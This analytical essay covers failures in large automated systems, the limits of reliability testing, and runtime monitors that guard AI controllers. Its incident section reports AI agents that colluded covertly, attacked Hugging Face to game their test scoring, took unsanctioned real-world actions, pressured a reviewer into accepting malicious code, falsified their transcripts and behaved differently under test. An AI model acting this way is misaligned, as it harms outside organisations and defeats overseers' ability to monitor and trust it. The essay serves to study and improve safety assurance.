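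Brummitt and colleagues note that in some grid models, measures against the smallest blackouts increase the risk of the largest, much as putting out every small forest fire leaves more wood for a big one. In the OPA model, lines gain capacity only after a blackout. An AI controller that prevented small blackouts might therefore remove the usual reason to strengthen the grid while demand kept growing. Engineers could avoid this by strengthening the grid after each near miss, as they would after a blackout.

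In military systems, slower handovers between people can loosen coupling, as they did when staff moved detections by hand before Maven. But a delay helps only if somebody uses it well. Perrow describes an incident over northern Iraq in which US fighters shot down two helicopters carrying UN peacekeeping officials, in clear weather and on an announced flight plan. The fighters had first challenged the helicopters by radio and flown past for a closer look. These checks failed because of many small mistakes and poor coordination between organisations. Delaying an AI system's strike recommendation by two minutes would likewise do little good if the reviewer had no independent information to check it against.

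## What recorded incidents show

Official investigations of failures record what interacted, what the people in charge had expected and sometimes how much the system had grown. They explain a single unexpected event better than they reveal a trend, because investigators study a system after it has failed and seldom count how often it worked.

### Friendly fire in Iraq

Patriot is a US air-defence system that shoots down incoming missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries fired at coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, investigated what had gone wrong.

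The electronic system for distinguishing friendly aircraft from enemy ones had performed very poorly. The batteries also had weak links to other radars and command posts, so a crew that doubted its own screen had little to check it against. Finally, the batteries worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained their operators to trust the software. That arrangement suits a heavy missile attack, when crews have no time to debate, but in 30 days of war the batteries engaged only nine missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

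This ratio matters because the same software, with the same error rate, is much more dangerous when real missiles are rarer. Suppose the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms. With nine real missiles, nearly a third of all alarms would be false. With 900, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false, and an operator who trusted every alarm would almost always be right.

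The investigators attributed the failures partly to the scale of the operation. With about 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, there were probably millions of occasions on which a battery could observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could kill somebody. This risk came from heavy use, without any change in the system. The Defense Science Board wrote that the poor identification was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had already revealed it, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

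The batteries were too isolated, and the committee wanted better links between air-defence systems as well as more control by operators. The case therefore does not support the idea that more connections always bring more danger. The committee's conclusions are tentative in places because the data were often too poor to establish the exact causes.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) analyses the trading records and quotes the account that two US market regulators published that September. According to that account, the crash began when a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts (bets on the level of a share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

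This rule is sensible when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, trading was heavy because nervous traders were passing contracts among themselves while real buyers withdrew. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its earlier level. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 80,000, a program that sells 9% of volume raises its sales from 900 a minute to 7,200, and those sales may help keep volume high.

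High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts at first but then began to sell too, often taking the last offers at a given price before slower traders could reach them. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these firms did not cause the crash but made it worse. By 2:45 p.m., the remaining buy orders had fallen below 1% of their level at the start of the day, and the futures had lost 5.1% in 13 minutes.

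The exchange's computers then halted trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and over the next 23 minutes they rose 6.4%. But the disturbance had already spread to individual shares. Within 20 minutes, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those at the start of that period.

Chilton (2010), a member of one of the regulators, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" and blamed a combination of bad economic news, thin trading and the large sale. Each program seems to have followed its own rule, and the surprise came from their combined effect. Size played a part, since the sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's position in these futures since the start of the year. Tight coupling also played a part, because the trouble spread across markets faster than people could respond. The five-second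 pause loosened that coupling. The crash does not show whether markets with more trading programs crash more often. Finding that out would require comparing many markets, or studying one market over many years.

### Data centres that leave the grid together

Data centres provide better evidence about the effects of growth, because the same kind of failure has recurred while they have become bigger and more numerous. AI is one of the main reasons for building more of them, but the failures have involved simple protective equipment rather than AI.

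In July 2024, a device that shields a Virginia power line from lightning failed. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, describes the event in its *Incident Review*. The line's controls automatically tried to restore it, and each attempt reconnected it to the fault. Voltage in the area therefore dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second.

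Many data centres count such dips and typically switch to their own backup power after three within a minute, staying on it until somebody reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment, out of about 1,500 megawatts that data centres disconnected in total. The utility's equipment cleared every fault properly, and the data centres' equipment protected the computers as its owners intended. But different engineers had chosen how many times to try restoring the line and how many dips to tolerate, and the grid's operators had not foreseen how the two settings would interact.

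Two years later, the same thing happened on a larger scale. According to PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, a line in northern Virginia failed on the morning of 22 July 2026 and data centres disconnected 2,970 megawatts of demand. With less power flowing, voltage rose, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Because the first disconnection led to the second, this was a small cascade as well as a common-cause failure. Demand across the PJM grid fell by about 3.8%, from 99,984 megawatts to 96,205. Operators cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, so there was no serious harm.

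The event was the largest of its kind that PJM had experienced, but NERC had described the mechanism in January 2025 and warned that the risk could increase quickly as data centres grew. Six days before the 2026 event, the federal energy regulator had ordered NERC to write binding standards for these customers. In Carhart and colleagues' terms, the first large loss was unanticipated, but this one was at most unexpected, because people knew it was possible even though nobody knew when it would happen or how large it would be.

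The number of large losses may also be rising. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC counted two above 1,000 megawatts in 2025 and many more above 100. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a Power Magazine commentary by an engineer who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, reports that the count in Texas has climbed since 2023 and that NERC has concluded the events get bigger as data centres grow and cluster together. The engineer blames the industry's habit of copying one design from site to site, because thousands of nearly identical devices then react to the same dip.

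This is the strongest evidence in the public record that a type of failure has grown with the system. Even so, it doesn't show that any one data centre has become more likely to disconnect. In the following comparison, the first row uses PJM's figures and the second row is invented:

| | July 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand that disconnected | 1,500 MW | 3,800 MW |
| Data centre demand exposed to the dip | 3,000 MW | 8,000 MW |
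| Share that disconnected | 50% | 48% |

On these figures, the data centres have become slightly better at staying connected, but the loss has more than doubled. Grid operators have to plan for the loss in megawatts, so the trend is bad for them whether or not the equipment has improved. An engineer would need the share of load lost to judge whether it has, and the published figures do not include that.

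The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 also involved rising voltage, with far worse results. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found that voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another until both mainland systems collapsed. The trade publication Digital Substation (2026) reports that the cascade lasted about 90 seconds and cut off more than 31,000 megawatts of demand. It interprets the final report as attributing the blackout to poor voltage management rather than a particular technology. ENTSO-E called the blackout the first of its kind, which makes it a much clearer surprise than the losses in Virginia, but one such event can't show how often to expect others.

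### Failures in which nothing broke

For the UK's National Infrastructure Commission, Carhart and colleagues chose eight infrastructure failures from a list of sixteen. One was the disruption at London's Victoria and London Bridge stations in 2019. The stations' backup systems did not start because the power supply did not fail badly enough to trigger them. No component broke or departed from its design. A complete power failure might have been easier to handle, since it would have started the backups.

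Another case began with an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005. Heathrow airport ran short of fuel, drivers misunderstood what this meant for them, and many went to fill their tanks at the same time. The rush threatened the supply they were worried about. For this to happen, thousands of people who normally buy petrol at different times only had to react to the same news; the fuel network did not have to grow.

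Carhart and colleagues call this unwanted synchronisation. The other patterns they list are unwanted oscillation, where parts of a system swing back and forth between states; deadlock, where each part waits for another; and livelock, where parts keep adjusting to one another without settling. The data centres in Virginia also synchronised, but in response to voltage rather than news. A modern system may therefore surprise its operators with an old kind of failure, and the number of kinds of failure could grow much more slowly than the number of failures.

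Four of the eight cases happened between 2001 and 2007, and four between 2012 and 2019. The researchers chose them as illustrations, as in the companion review, so their dates are not evidence of a trend.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the incidents so far, the automated parts followed fixed rules. AI agents choose their own steps, and in July 2026 a large group of them did things that nobody had assigned them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, to test how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what some of the agents did in its report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

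About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message. One agent later handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others.

Mistakes in the test had made the task impossible for many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat. They tried to get a passing score anyway, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some risked their own scores by running experiments that gave the others useful information, and together the agents achieved results that none could have achieved alone.

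Number clearly mattered. As with the agents that withheld information in the simulated company, a test of one agent would have missed this behaviour. A larger group also has more chances to include one agent that sets up a channel, after which the rest only have to discover it. If one agent in 10,000 would do so, a run of 100 agents has a 1% chance of including one, and a run of 30,000 has a 95% chance. (The rate is invented.)

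But several other conditions were unusual. OpenAI described one of the models, an internal one, as highly persistent, many tasks had no legitimate solution, and the agents' supposed isolation was incomplete. Separating these causes would require repeating the test with different numbers of agents and everything else unchanged. The controlled experiments on agent teams used at most 100 agents and involved very different work.

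It is also unclear whether to count the incident as one event, 700 events or 70,000. As a share of "tens of thousands", 1,200 agents could be from about 1% to 12%. Neither percentage is the chance that an agent would misbehave on its own, since most of these agents joined something that others had started.

### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

AISI, the UK government's AI testing body, found a smaller case two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them access to the internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse, so the conditions were not those of ordinary products. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions that affected or targeted real people and organisations:

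| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it had not anticipated behaviour this extensive or severe, and it says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped it.

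The large difference between Mythos 5 and the other models is only weak evidence that more capable models misbehave more, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused things that an earlier one had left on the internet. One unusual run may have raised the total for Mythos 5. The 44 clean runs from the other models are also weak evidence. If those models misbehaved in 5% of runs, there would still be about a 10% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 44 runs.

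As in OpenAI's test, some of the tasks were faulty. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. The number of incidents therefore depends partly on how many faulty tasks the testers happen to set, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. An agent in a control room might face a similar problem if its instructions conflicted during an emergency.

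AISI also says it was surprised partly because it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The improvement in models was enough to make the judgement wrong, even without more agents or connections. An operator could make the same mistake by giving a new model the same permissions as the old one.

### Why rising counts are hard to interpret

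Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported AISI's findings and cases that a second testing organisation disclosed on the same day. It described them as part of a growing string of disclosures. Disclosures could have increased because agents misbehaved more often, because testers ran more agents or because people had started looking for misbehaviour.

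Some evidence supports the last explanation. After discovering its own case, AISI began to audit past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, so the count for earlier months could still rise. But publicity doesn't explain every case, because AISI found its own through a security alarm about unusual data transfers.

Better detection can make incidents appear to increase when they are actually decreasing. Suppose investigators notice 10% of 1,000 incidents one year and half of 500 incidents the next. The published count rises from 100 to 250 while the true number halves. The published count can also fall while the true number rises, if a company becomes more secretive or its monitoring fails to keep up with its agents.

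Public collections such as the AI Incident Database have grown over the years, but they depend heavily on news reports. They are likely to include a failure that embarrasses a famous company and to miss a confusing alarm summary at a small water company. They also include many deliberate abuses, such as fraud with faked voices, in which the AI did what its user wanted. A rising total may therefore reflect more press interest or more crime, and is weak evidence about unexpected behaviour in power grids or armed forces.

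Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often they occur without a count of the opportunities for something to go wrong, because the total can rise while the rate falls. The Pentagon's AI services gained users so quickly between December 2025 and September 2026 that even if incidents had increased tenfold, the rate per user could still have fallen.

Near misses are even harder to find, partly because they can look like successes. The commentary in Power Magazine points out that a data centre that switches smoothly to backup power has worked as intended, and its own log may not record a problem. PJM notes that data centres are not yet subject to NERC's reliability standards. Anyone who wants to know how often they almost disconnect would have to ask each owner.

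The people who hold the evidence often have reasons to keep it private. In finance, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the regulator ended academic access to the relevant data after they published their first results, so they could not measure one of the effects they had proposed. METR had unusually good access to OpenAI's records, but OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where it marks otherwise in the text. It also admits that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of its drafting and editing choices.

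AI agents can themselves make incident records less reliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. It also had to rely on other AI agents to read most of the material, and these were often unreliable. An incident count based on agents' own logs could therefore miss the behaviour it is meant to count.

Defence is the hardest sector to judge. The public summary of the Patriot investigation is only a few pages long, and the full report is secret. The summary exists because people died and allies were involved. If a targeting system nearly marked a friendly convoy as a target during an exercise and a sergeant corrected it, there would normally be no public record. A long period without reported incidents in a military system may therefore mean that the system is safe, that people are catching its mistakes, or that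 its mistakes have not been made public.

### What a usable rate would need

A rate that could settle the question would divide the number of unexpected events by the number of opportunities, and do so for systems of different scale. Each part of this calculation requires records that organisations would have to start keeping before the events occur:

- A fixed definition of an event. It should refer to what operators had predicted in advance, and it should settle whether 700 agents in one attack count once or 700 times.
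- A count of opportunities, including the ones where nothing happened. For an agent this could be the number of tasks, and for a targeting system the number of objects it labelled.
- An estimate of how many events went unnoticed.
- A record of each kind of scale at the time, because a count that mixes larger models with longer tasks cannot show which of them mattered.

For the data centres, this would mean recording every voltage dip, how much demand was exposed to it and how much disconnected. Engineers could then compare small sites with large ones, and isolated sites with clusters. They would probably find the effect of size within a few years, because power line faults are common and meters already measure the demand.

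Comparing the findings of two reviewers can give an estimate of how many events went unnoticed. Suppose two reviewers separately search the same set of agent transcripts. The first finds 20 unsanctioned actions, and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second reviewer found half of the first one's cases, so a reasonable guess is that the second found half of all cases, which gives a total of 30. The reviewers found 25 between them, so about five remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if some actions are hard for both reviewers to spot, so two copies of one AI model would be a poor choice of reviewers.

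Some of the missing information about AI agents exists only inside the companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to search training data for similar earlier incidents, rerun the models involved and interview staff. This would help establish whether the July attack was the first such episode or only the first to reach another company.

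A simulation can provide a clearer count of the opportunities for unexpected behaviour, as AISI's later test of OpenAI's models did. But it measures behaviour only in scenarios the testers wrote, and such situations may be rare in real use. The field record is more relevant but usually contains too few events to estimate a rate precisely. The Patriot case has an unusually good count for a military system, with two wrongful engagements in about 41,000 flights, or roughly one in 20,000. If such engagements occur independently, two of them are compatible with an underlying rate between one in 170,000 flights and one in 6,000. Even a rate five times higher or lower in a second war would not, on its own, be convincing evidence that the underlying rate had changed.

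## How much testing can prove about a large system

Incident records accumulate only once a system is in service, whereas testing can start earlier and include as many trials as resources allow. But even a test record with no failures proves less about a system than most people would expect.

### The limit after a clean test

As with repeated use, the chance that a system gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is its chance of failing on each one. A tester who has seen *n* clean trials can ask how large *p* could be before such a record became implausible. By convention this often means a chance below 5%, so the tester solves

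(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system completes n trials without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails at most about three times in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. If the system fails once during the test, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs almost 60% more trials to support the same claim.

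The formula also works for hours of operation. To support a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours, a system needs about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one unit. Ten thousand identical units running at the same time would still need 34 years.

Some safety-critical systems do have to meet a target like this. Such requirements prompted Littlewood and Strigini to write *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). In the 1993 paper, they considered whether anyone could demonstrate that software met these requirements. They looked at testing, trends in reliability as engineers fix faults, calculations from a system's structure, and records of good engineering practice. Combining these kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one of them, but they concluded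 that it still falls well short of what the requirements demand.

### Repairs and backups

An engineer might object that programs improve during testing, because each failure reveals a fault that the engineer then fixes. Butler and Finelli (1993) examined this objection at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using data from an earlier experiment in which researchers had removed faults from a program one at a time. The chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth.

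Butler and Finelli then extended the trend to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, for a program that handles ten inputs a second. To reach that target, engineers would have to remove 23 faults. Finding the last one would take 340,000 years, because the faults that remain by then hardly ever cause a failure.

Backups don't avoid the problem either. Three separately written programs could vote on every output, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong together. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, each of the three pairs should fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But if a shared misunderstanding makes two of them fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who assumed independence would then believe the system to be about 300 times safer than it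 is.

The assumption that different versions of a program fail independently has not held in practice. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. AI models that check one another are also prone to failing together.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its most demanding safety level. But another part of the standard recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with such techniques.

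### Miles on the road

Road vehicles have a less extreme target, because people crash often enough to provide a benchmark. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a failure to show that they were no worse than human drivers. They imagined 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Applying their formula to the rates they give for three kinds of event produces the following figures, at 95% confidence:

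| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |

A developer could therefore hope to learn about crashes before launch but not about deaths. Real cars will also have some failures, which lengthens the test. Kalra and Paddock found that if the cars' death rate equalled that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die. This would take 100 cars 400 years, and longer if the cars were safer, because deaths would be rarer.

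### What evidence from before the test can add

Testers almost always know something about a system before they test it. The design may be very simple, or a similar system may have run for years. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor combine this evidence with the test results. The assessor states how plausible each failure rate seemed before testing, then updates those beliefs using the results. But an optimistic starting belief can produce an optimistic conclusion with very little testing. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes the true probability of failure, which is generally unknown, from what an assessor can infer from the evidence.

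Conservative Bayesian methods reduce this risk because the assessor has to commit to much less. The assessor might say only, "I am 90% confident that this controller fails at most once in a million hours." The calculation then uses the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with that statement.

Take an assessor who starts there and wants 95% confidence that the controller fails at most once in 100,000 hours. In the worst case, the 90% belongs entirely to a rate of exactly one in a million (call it *a*), and the other 10% to a rate just above one in 100,000 (call it *b*). The odds in the controller's favour start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. A clean run of *t* hours multiplies them by e^((*b* − *a*)*t*), so the test needs

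*t* = log(19/9) / (*b* − *a*) ≈ 83,000 hours.

Without the earlier evidence, the 3/*n* formula would require 300,000 hours. The assessor has saved nearly three-quarters of the testing.

With this method, however, no amount of failure-free testing can raise the assessor's confidence above 90% for the original claim of one failure in a million hours. In the worst case, the remaining probability is on a failure rate only slightly higher, which would produce almost the same test results.

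Testing can also add almost no confidence when the target is very strict. An assessor might be 94% sure that a system has no dangerous faults, and want 95% confidence that it fails at most once in a billion hours. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, gaining that extra percentage point would take 193 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 22,000 years. Nearly all the confidence has to come from the argument that the design is sound, which engineers set out in a safety case. If that argument is wrong, a feasible test may well not reveal it.

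### How growth weakens the evidence

The 3/*n* bound applies to the mix of situations in the test, and a larger system can get into more situations. Suppose 30,000 clean tests support an overall failure rate of at most one in 10,000. If each test exercised one pair of components in a network of ten, each of the 45 pairs would get about 667 tests, and the bound for any one pair would be about 0.45%. In a network of 100 components, each of the 4,950 pairs would get about six tests, and those results would be consistent with a pair that fails 39% of the time.

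Tests that each cover many pairs do much better than this, and the NIST data suggest that few software failures require larger combinations to trigger them. Such tests help less with AI agents. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that an accurate reliability analysis is feasible only if it has to include few interacting components and their failures affect one another in simple ways.

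Longer tasks allow fewer tests in the same time. In 3,000 hours, a tester can run 3,000 one-hour tasks or 75 forty-hour tasks. If none failed, the one-hour tasks would support a failure rate of at most 0.1% per task, and the forty-hour tasks a rate of at most 4%. The bound per hour is the same in both cases, so task length doesn't matter if every hour carries the same risk. But an agent's mistakes can build up over a long task, so forty separate one-hour tests are a poor substitute for one forty-hour test. Butler and Finelli note that if the chance of failure changes during a mission, testers have to measure it at each stage, which takes even more testing.

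Updates to a system can make earlier test results irrelevant. Butler and Finelli treat each repaired version of a program as a new program. Engineers can often trace which functions a repair to conventional software affects, but further training can alter any of a model's parameters, so they have a much harder time knowing which test results still apply.

The cost of starting again is easy to calculate. If 1,000 substations run the same model for three months without a failure, they accumulate about 2.2 million hours, which supports a rate of at most one failure in 730,000 hours. If they kept the model for ten clean years, they could claim one in 29 million. An operator that updates every quarter and discards the old results never gets beyond the weaker claim. (Both figures are generous, because copies of one model don't fail independently.)

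The old model's record usually shouldn't be discarded entirely, because it is still evidence about the new model to the extent that the two behave alike. Somebody has to check how far they do. OpenAI checked this for ChatGPT by having unreleased models answer past conversations. AISI's experience shows the risk of not checking, since it had carried over a judgement about internet access from earlier, weaker models.

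Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, in which case a clean record says little about their behaviour in service.

### The ceiling of current evaluations

METR's "time horizon" is the most widely quoted measure of the length of task an AI agent can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent takes.

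It has been difficult to keep the test set hard enough for newer models. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded it from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even the larger set as already "nearly saturated". In May, METR added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

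The shortage of long tasks largely explains this. A model that attempted each of the 31 longest tasks once and completed them all could still have a failure rate of about 9% on tasks like them. METR runs each task six times, but this adds less information than six independent trials would. When it tested GPT-5 on tasks near the model's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also found that the estimates depend more on the analyst's choices as models solve more of the hard tasks.

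METR has since published newer evaluations. Its November update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The 16-hour ceiling therefore applies to the older test set. But METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

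Each extension takes more work than the last, because somebody has to build the long tasks and time people doing them. A contributor to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a LessWrong discussion, expected this difficulty to grow exponentially. Equal steps on the scale also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that they get little harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

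For infrastructure, the 50% success rate is a bigger limitation than the length of the tasks. METR's formula for the task length at which a model succeeds with probability *q* is

*h* × (1/*q* − 1)^(1/β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, an invented value, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. At 99.9% it would be under a minute. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The longer tasks in the new test set do not solve this problem.

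Results on a test set may also overstate what a model can do at work. METR's older tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed, without help, 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both figures had risen sharply since March, but they are far below what a week-long horizon would suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds that horizons at 80% success estimated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure. The exact ratio means little because the two kinds of task differ in many ways, but a gap this large is a good reason for operators to test a model on their own work.

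### Evidence that grows with the system

More use also produces more evidence. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, but 100,000 cars driving at the same rate would need less than five days. Simulators can run around the clock, and AI can write and grade tests. If these sources of evidence grow as fast as the systems do, testing might keep up.

Fleet data can only come from cars already on the road, so the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. Growing the fleet doesn't remove this risk, because a larger fleet also has more opportunities to fail. After *n* uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*n*, so the operator still has to allow for up to three failures over the next *n* uses, whether *n* is a thousand or a billion. Doubling the fleet provides evidence about the failure rate twice as fast, but it doesn't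 make the operator any more certain of getting through the next year without a failure.

Finding no failures is also weaker evidence if reviewers miss some. If they catch only a fraction *d* of failures, the bound is 3/(*dn*) instead of 3/*n*. If reviewers had checked all of GenAI.mil's first 57 million prompts and found no dangerous answer, the bound would be one in 19 million. If they could recognise only a tenth of dangerous answers, it would be one in 1.9 million.

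Simulation avoids the danger to the public, and it works especially well for systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system to their target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, if each test took a tenth of a second:

| How often the system makes a decision in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| Ten times a second | 1.14 million years |
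| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 16 months |
| Once a month | 16 days |

They warned that these times are optimistic, because someone must also check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. A mistake in a simulator can also affect every run. If there is a 1% chance that its designers left out a condition that makes the system fail, a billion runs without a failure won't reduce that 1%.

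Automated testing has so far been better at running tests than at designing them. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked AI models to devise new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. METR also uses language models to flag runs in which an agent may have cheated, but people still review the flagged runs. Testing is therefore still limited by the time people have for review, and replacing them with another model would bring back the problem of shared mistakes.

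The optimistic argument is strongest for decisions that are frequent, recorded and reversible. A model that forecasts demand every 15 minutes at 1,000 substations makes 35 million forecasts a year, and meters show the error in each one soon afterwards. Neighbouring substations share the same weather, so the forecasts amount to far fewer than 35 million independent trials, but still a large number. Operators can usually correct for a wrong forecast with reserve power, so they can safely learn from failures in service. They could not do that with a controller whose first mistake might black out a city.

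Emergencies provide much less evidence. If 50 utilities used the same AI system to restore power after severe storms, and each had one such storm every ten years, the group would see five a year. It would take about 300 restorations without a failure, or 60 years, to support a claim that the system fails in fewer than 1% of storms. By then the utilities would have replaced the model many times. Simulated storms could provide some of the missing evidence, but only as far as the simulations' designers understood how the grid and its customers behave in a disaster.

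Reliability is even harder to prove in combat. Even if the Patriot batteries had made no mistakes in the 41,000 coalition flights over Iraq, the record could not have shown that wrongful engagements were rarer than about one in 14,000 flights, and it would have applied only to that war. Opponents also adapt, so a clean record may not stay relevant for long. Meter readings quickly reveal errors in a demand forecast, but a targeting system gets no such quick correction. After a strike, there may be nobody who can safely check whether the building was labelled correctly, and a strike on the wrong building cannot be undone.

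## How critical systems are assured when behaviour cannot be fully predicted

Testing can't prove that an AI controller will never give a dangerous command, but engineers can build the system around it so that such a command does little damage. To do this, they need to know which outcomes are unacceptable, and that is often much easier than knowing everything the AI might do. For example, a power line's operator can look up how much it safely carries, even though nobody could list every reason a controller might overload it.

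### One command on a hot evening

Suppose a single line supplies a town and can safely carry 100 megawatts. An AI model controls the town's batteries, charging them when power is cheap and discharging them when demand is high. One hot evening, the line is carrying 90 megawatts when a demand meter in the town fails. The model treats the missing reading as a sharp drop in demand and orders the batteries to charge at 30 megawatts, which would put 120 megawatts on the line.

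The model may act only within an operating envelope, the stated conditions in which engineers have shown the system to be safe. Here the envelope might have three conditions:

- The line carries no more than 94 megawatts.
- Two separate meters on the line agree about the flow.
- The batteries hold at least a fifth of their full charge.

A small program called a monitor checks each command before it reaches the batteries. It adds 30 to 90, gets a result above 94 and blocks the command. A second, much simpler controller then takes over. It ignores prices and discharges the batteries at 15 megawatts, which brings the line down to 75. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this kind of arrangement in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The complicated controller runs the batteries most of the time, and the simple one only has to be safe.

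Engineers can verify the simple controller by proving mathematically that it keeps the line within its limit from any starting point inside the envelope. The proof is feasible because the controller has only a few rules, but it depends on assumptions about the equipment, such as how fast the flow can change.

The envelope ends at 94 megawatts instead of 100 because the takeover isn't instant. If the flow can rise by 2 megawatts a second and the takeover needs 3 seconds, the line could gain another 6 megawatts in the meantime. Suppose the operator doubles the number of batteries without changing the AI, so that the flow can rise by 4 megawatts a second. The envelope then has to end at 88 megawatts, and an ordinary hot evening at 90 falls outside it. The operator must slow the batteries or speed up the takeover.

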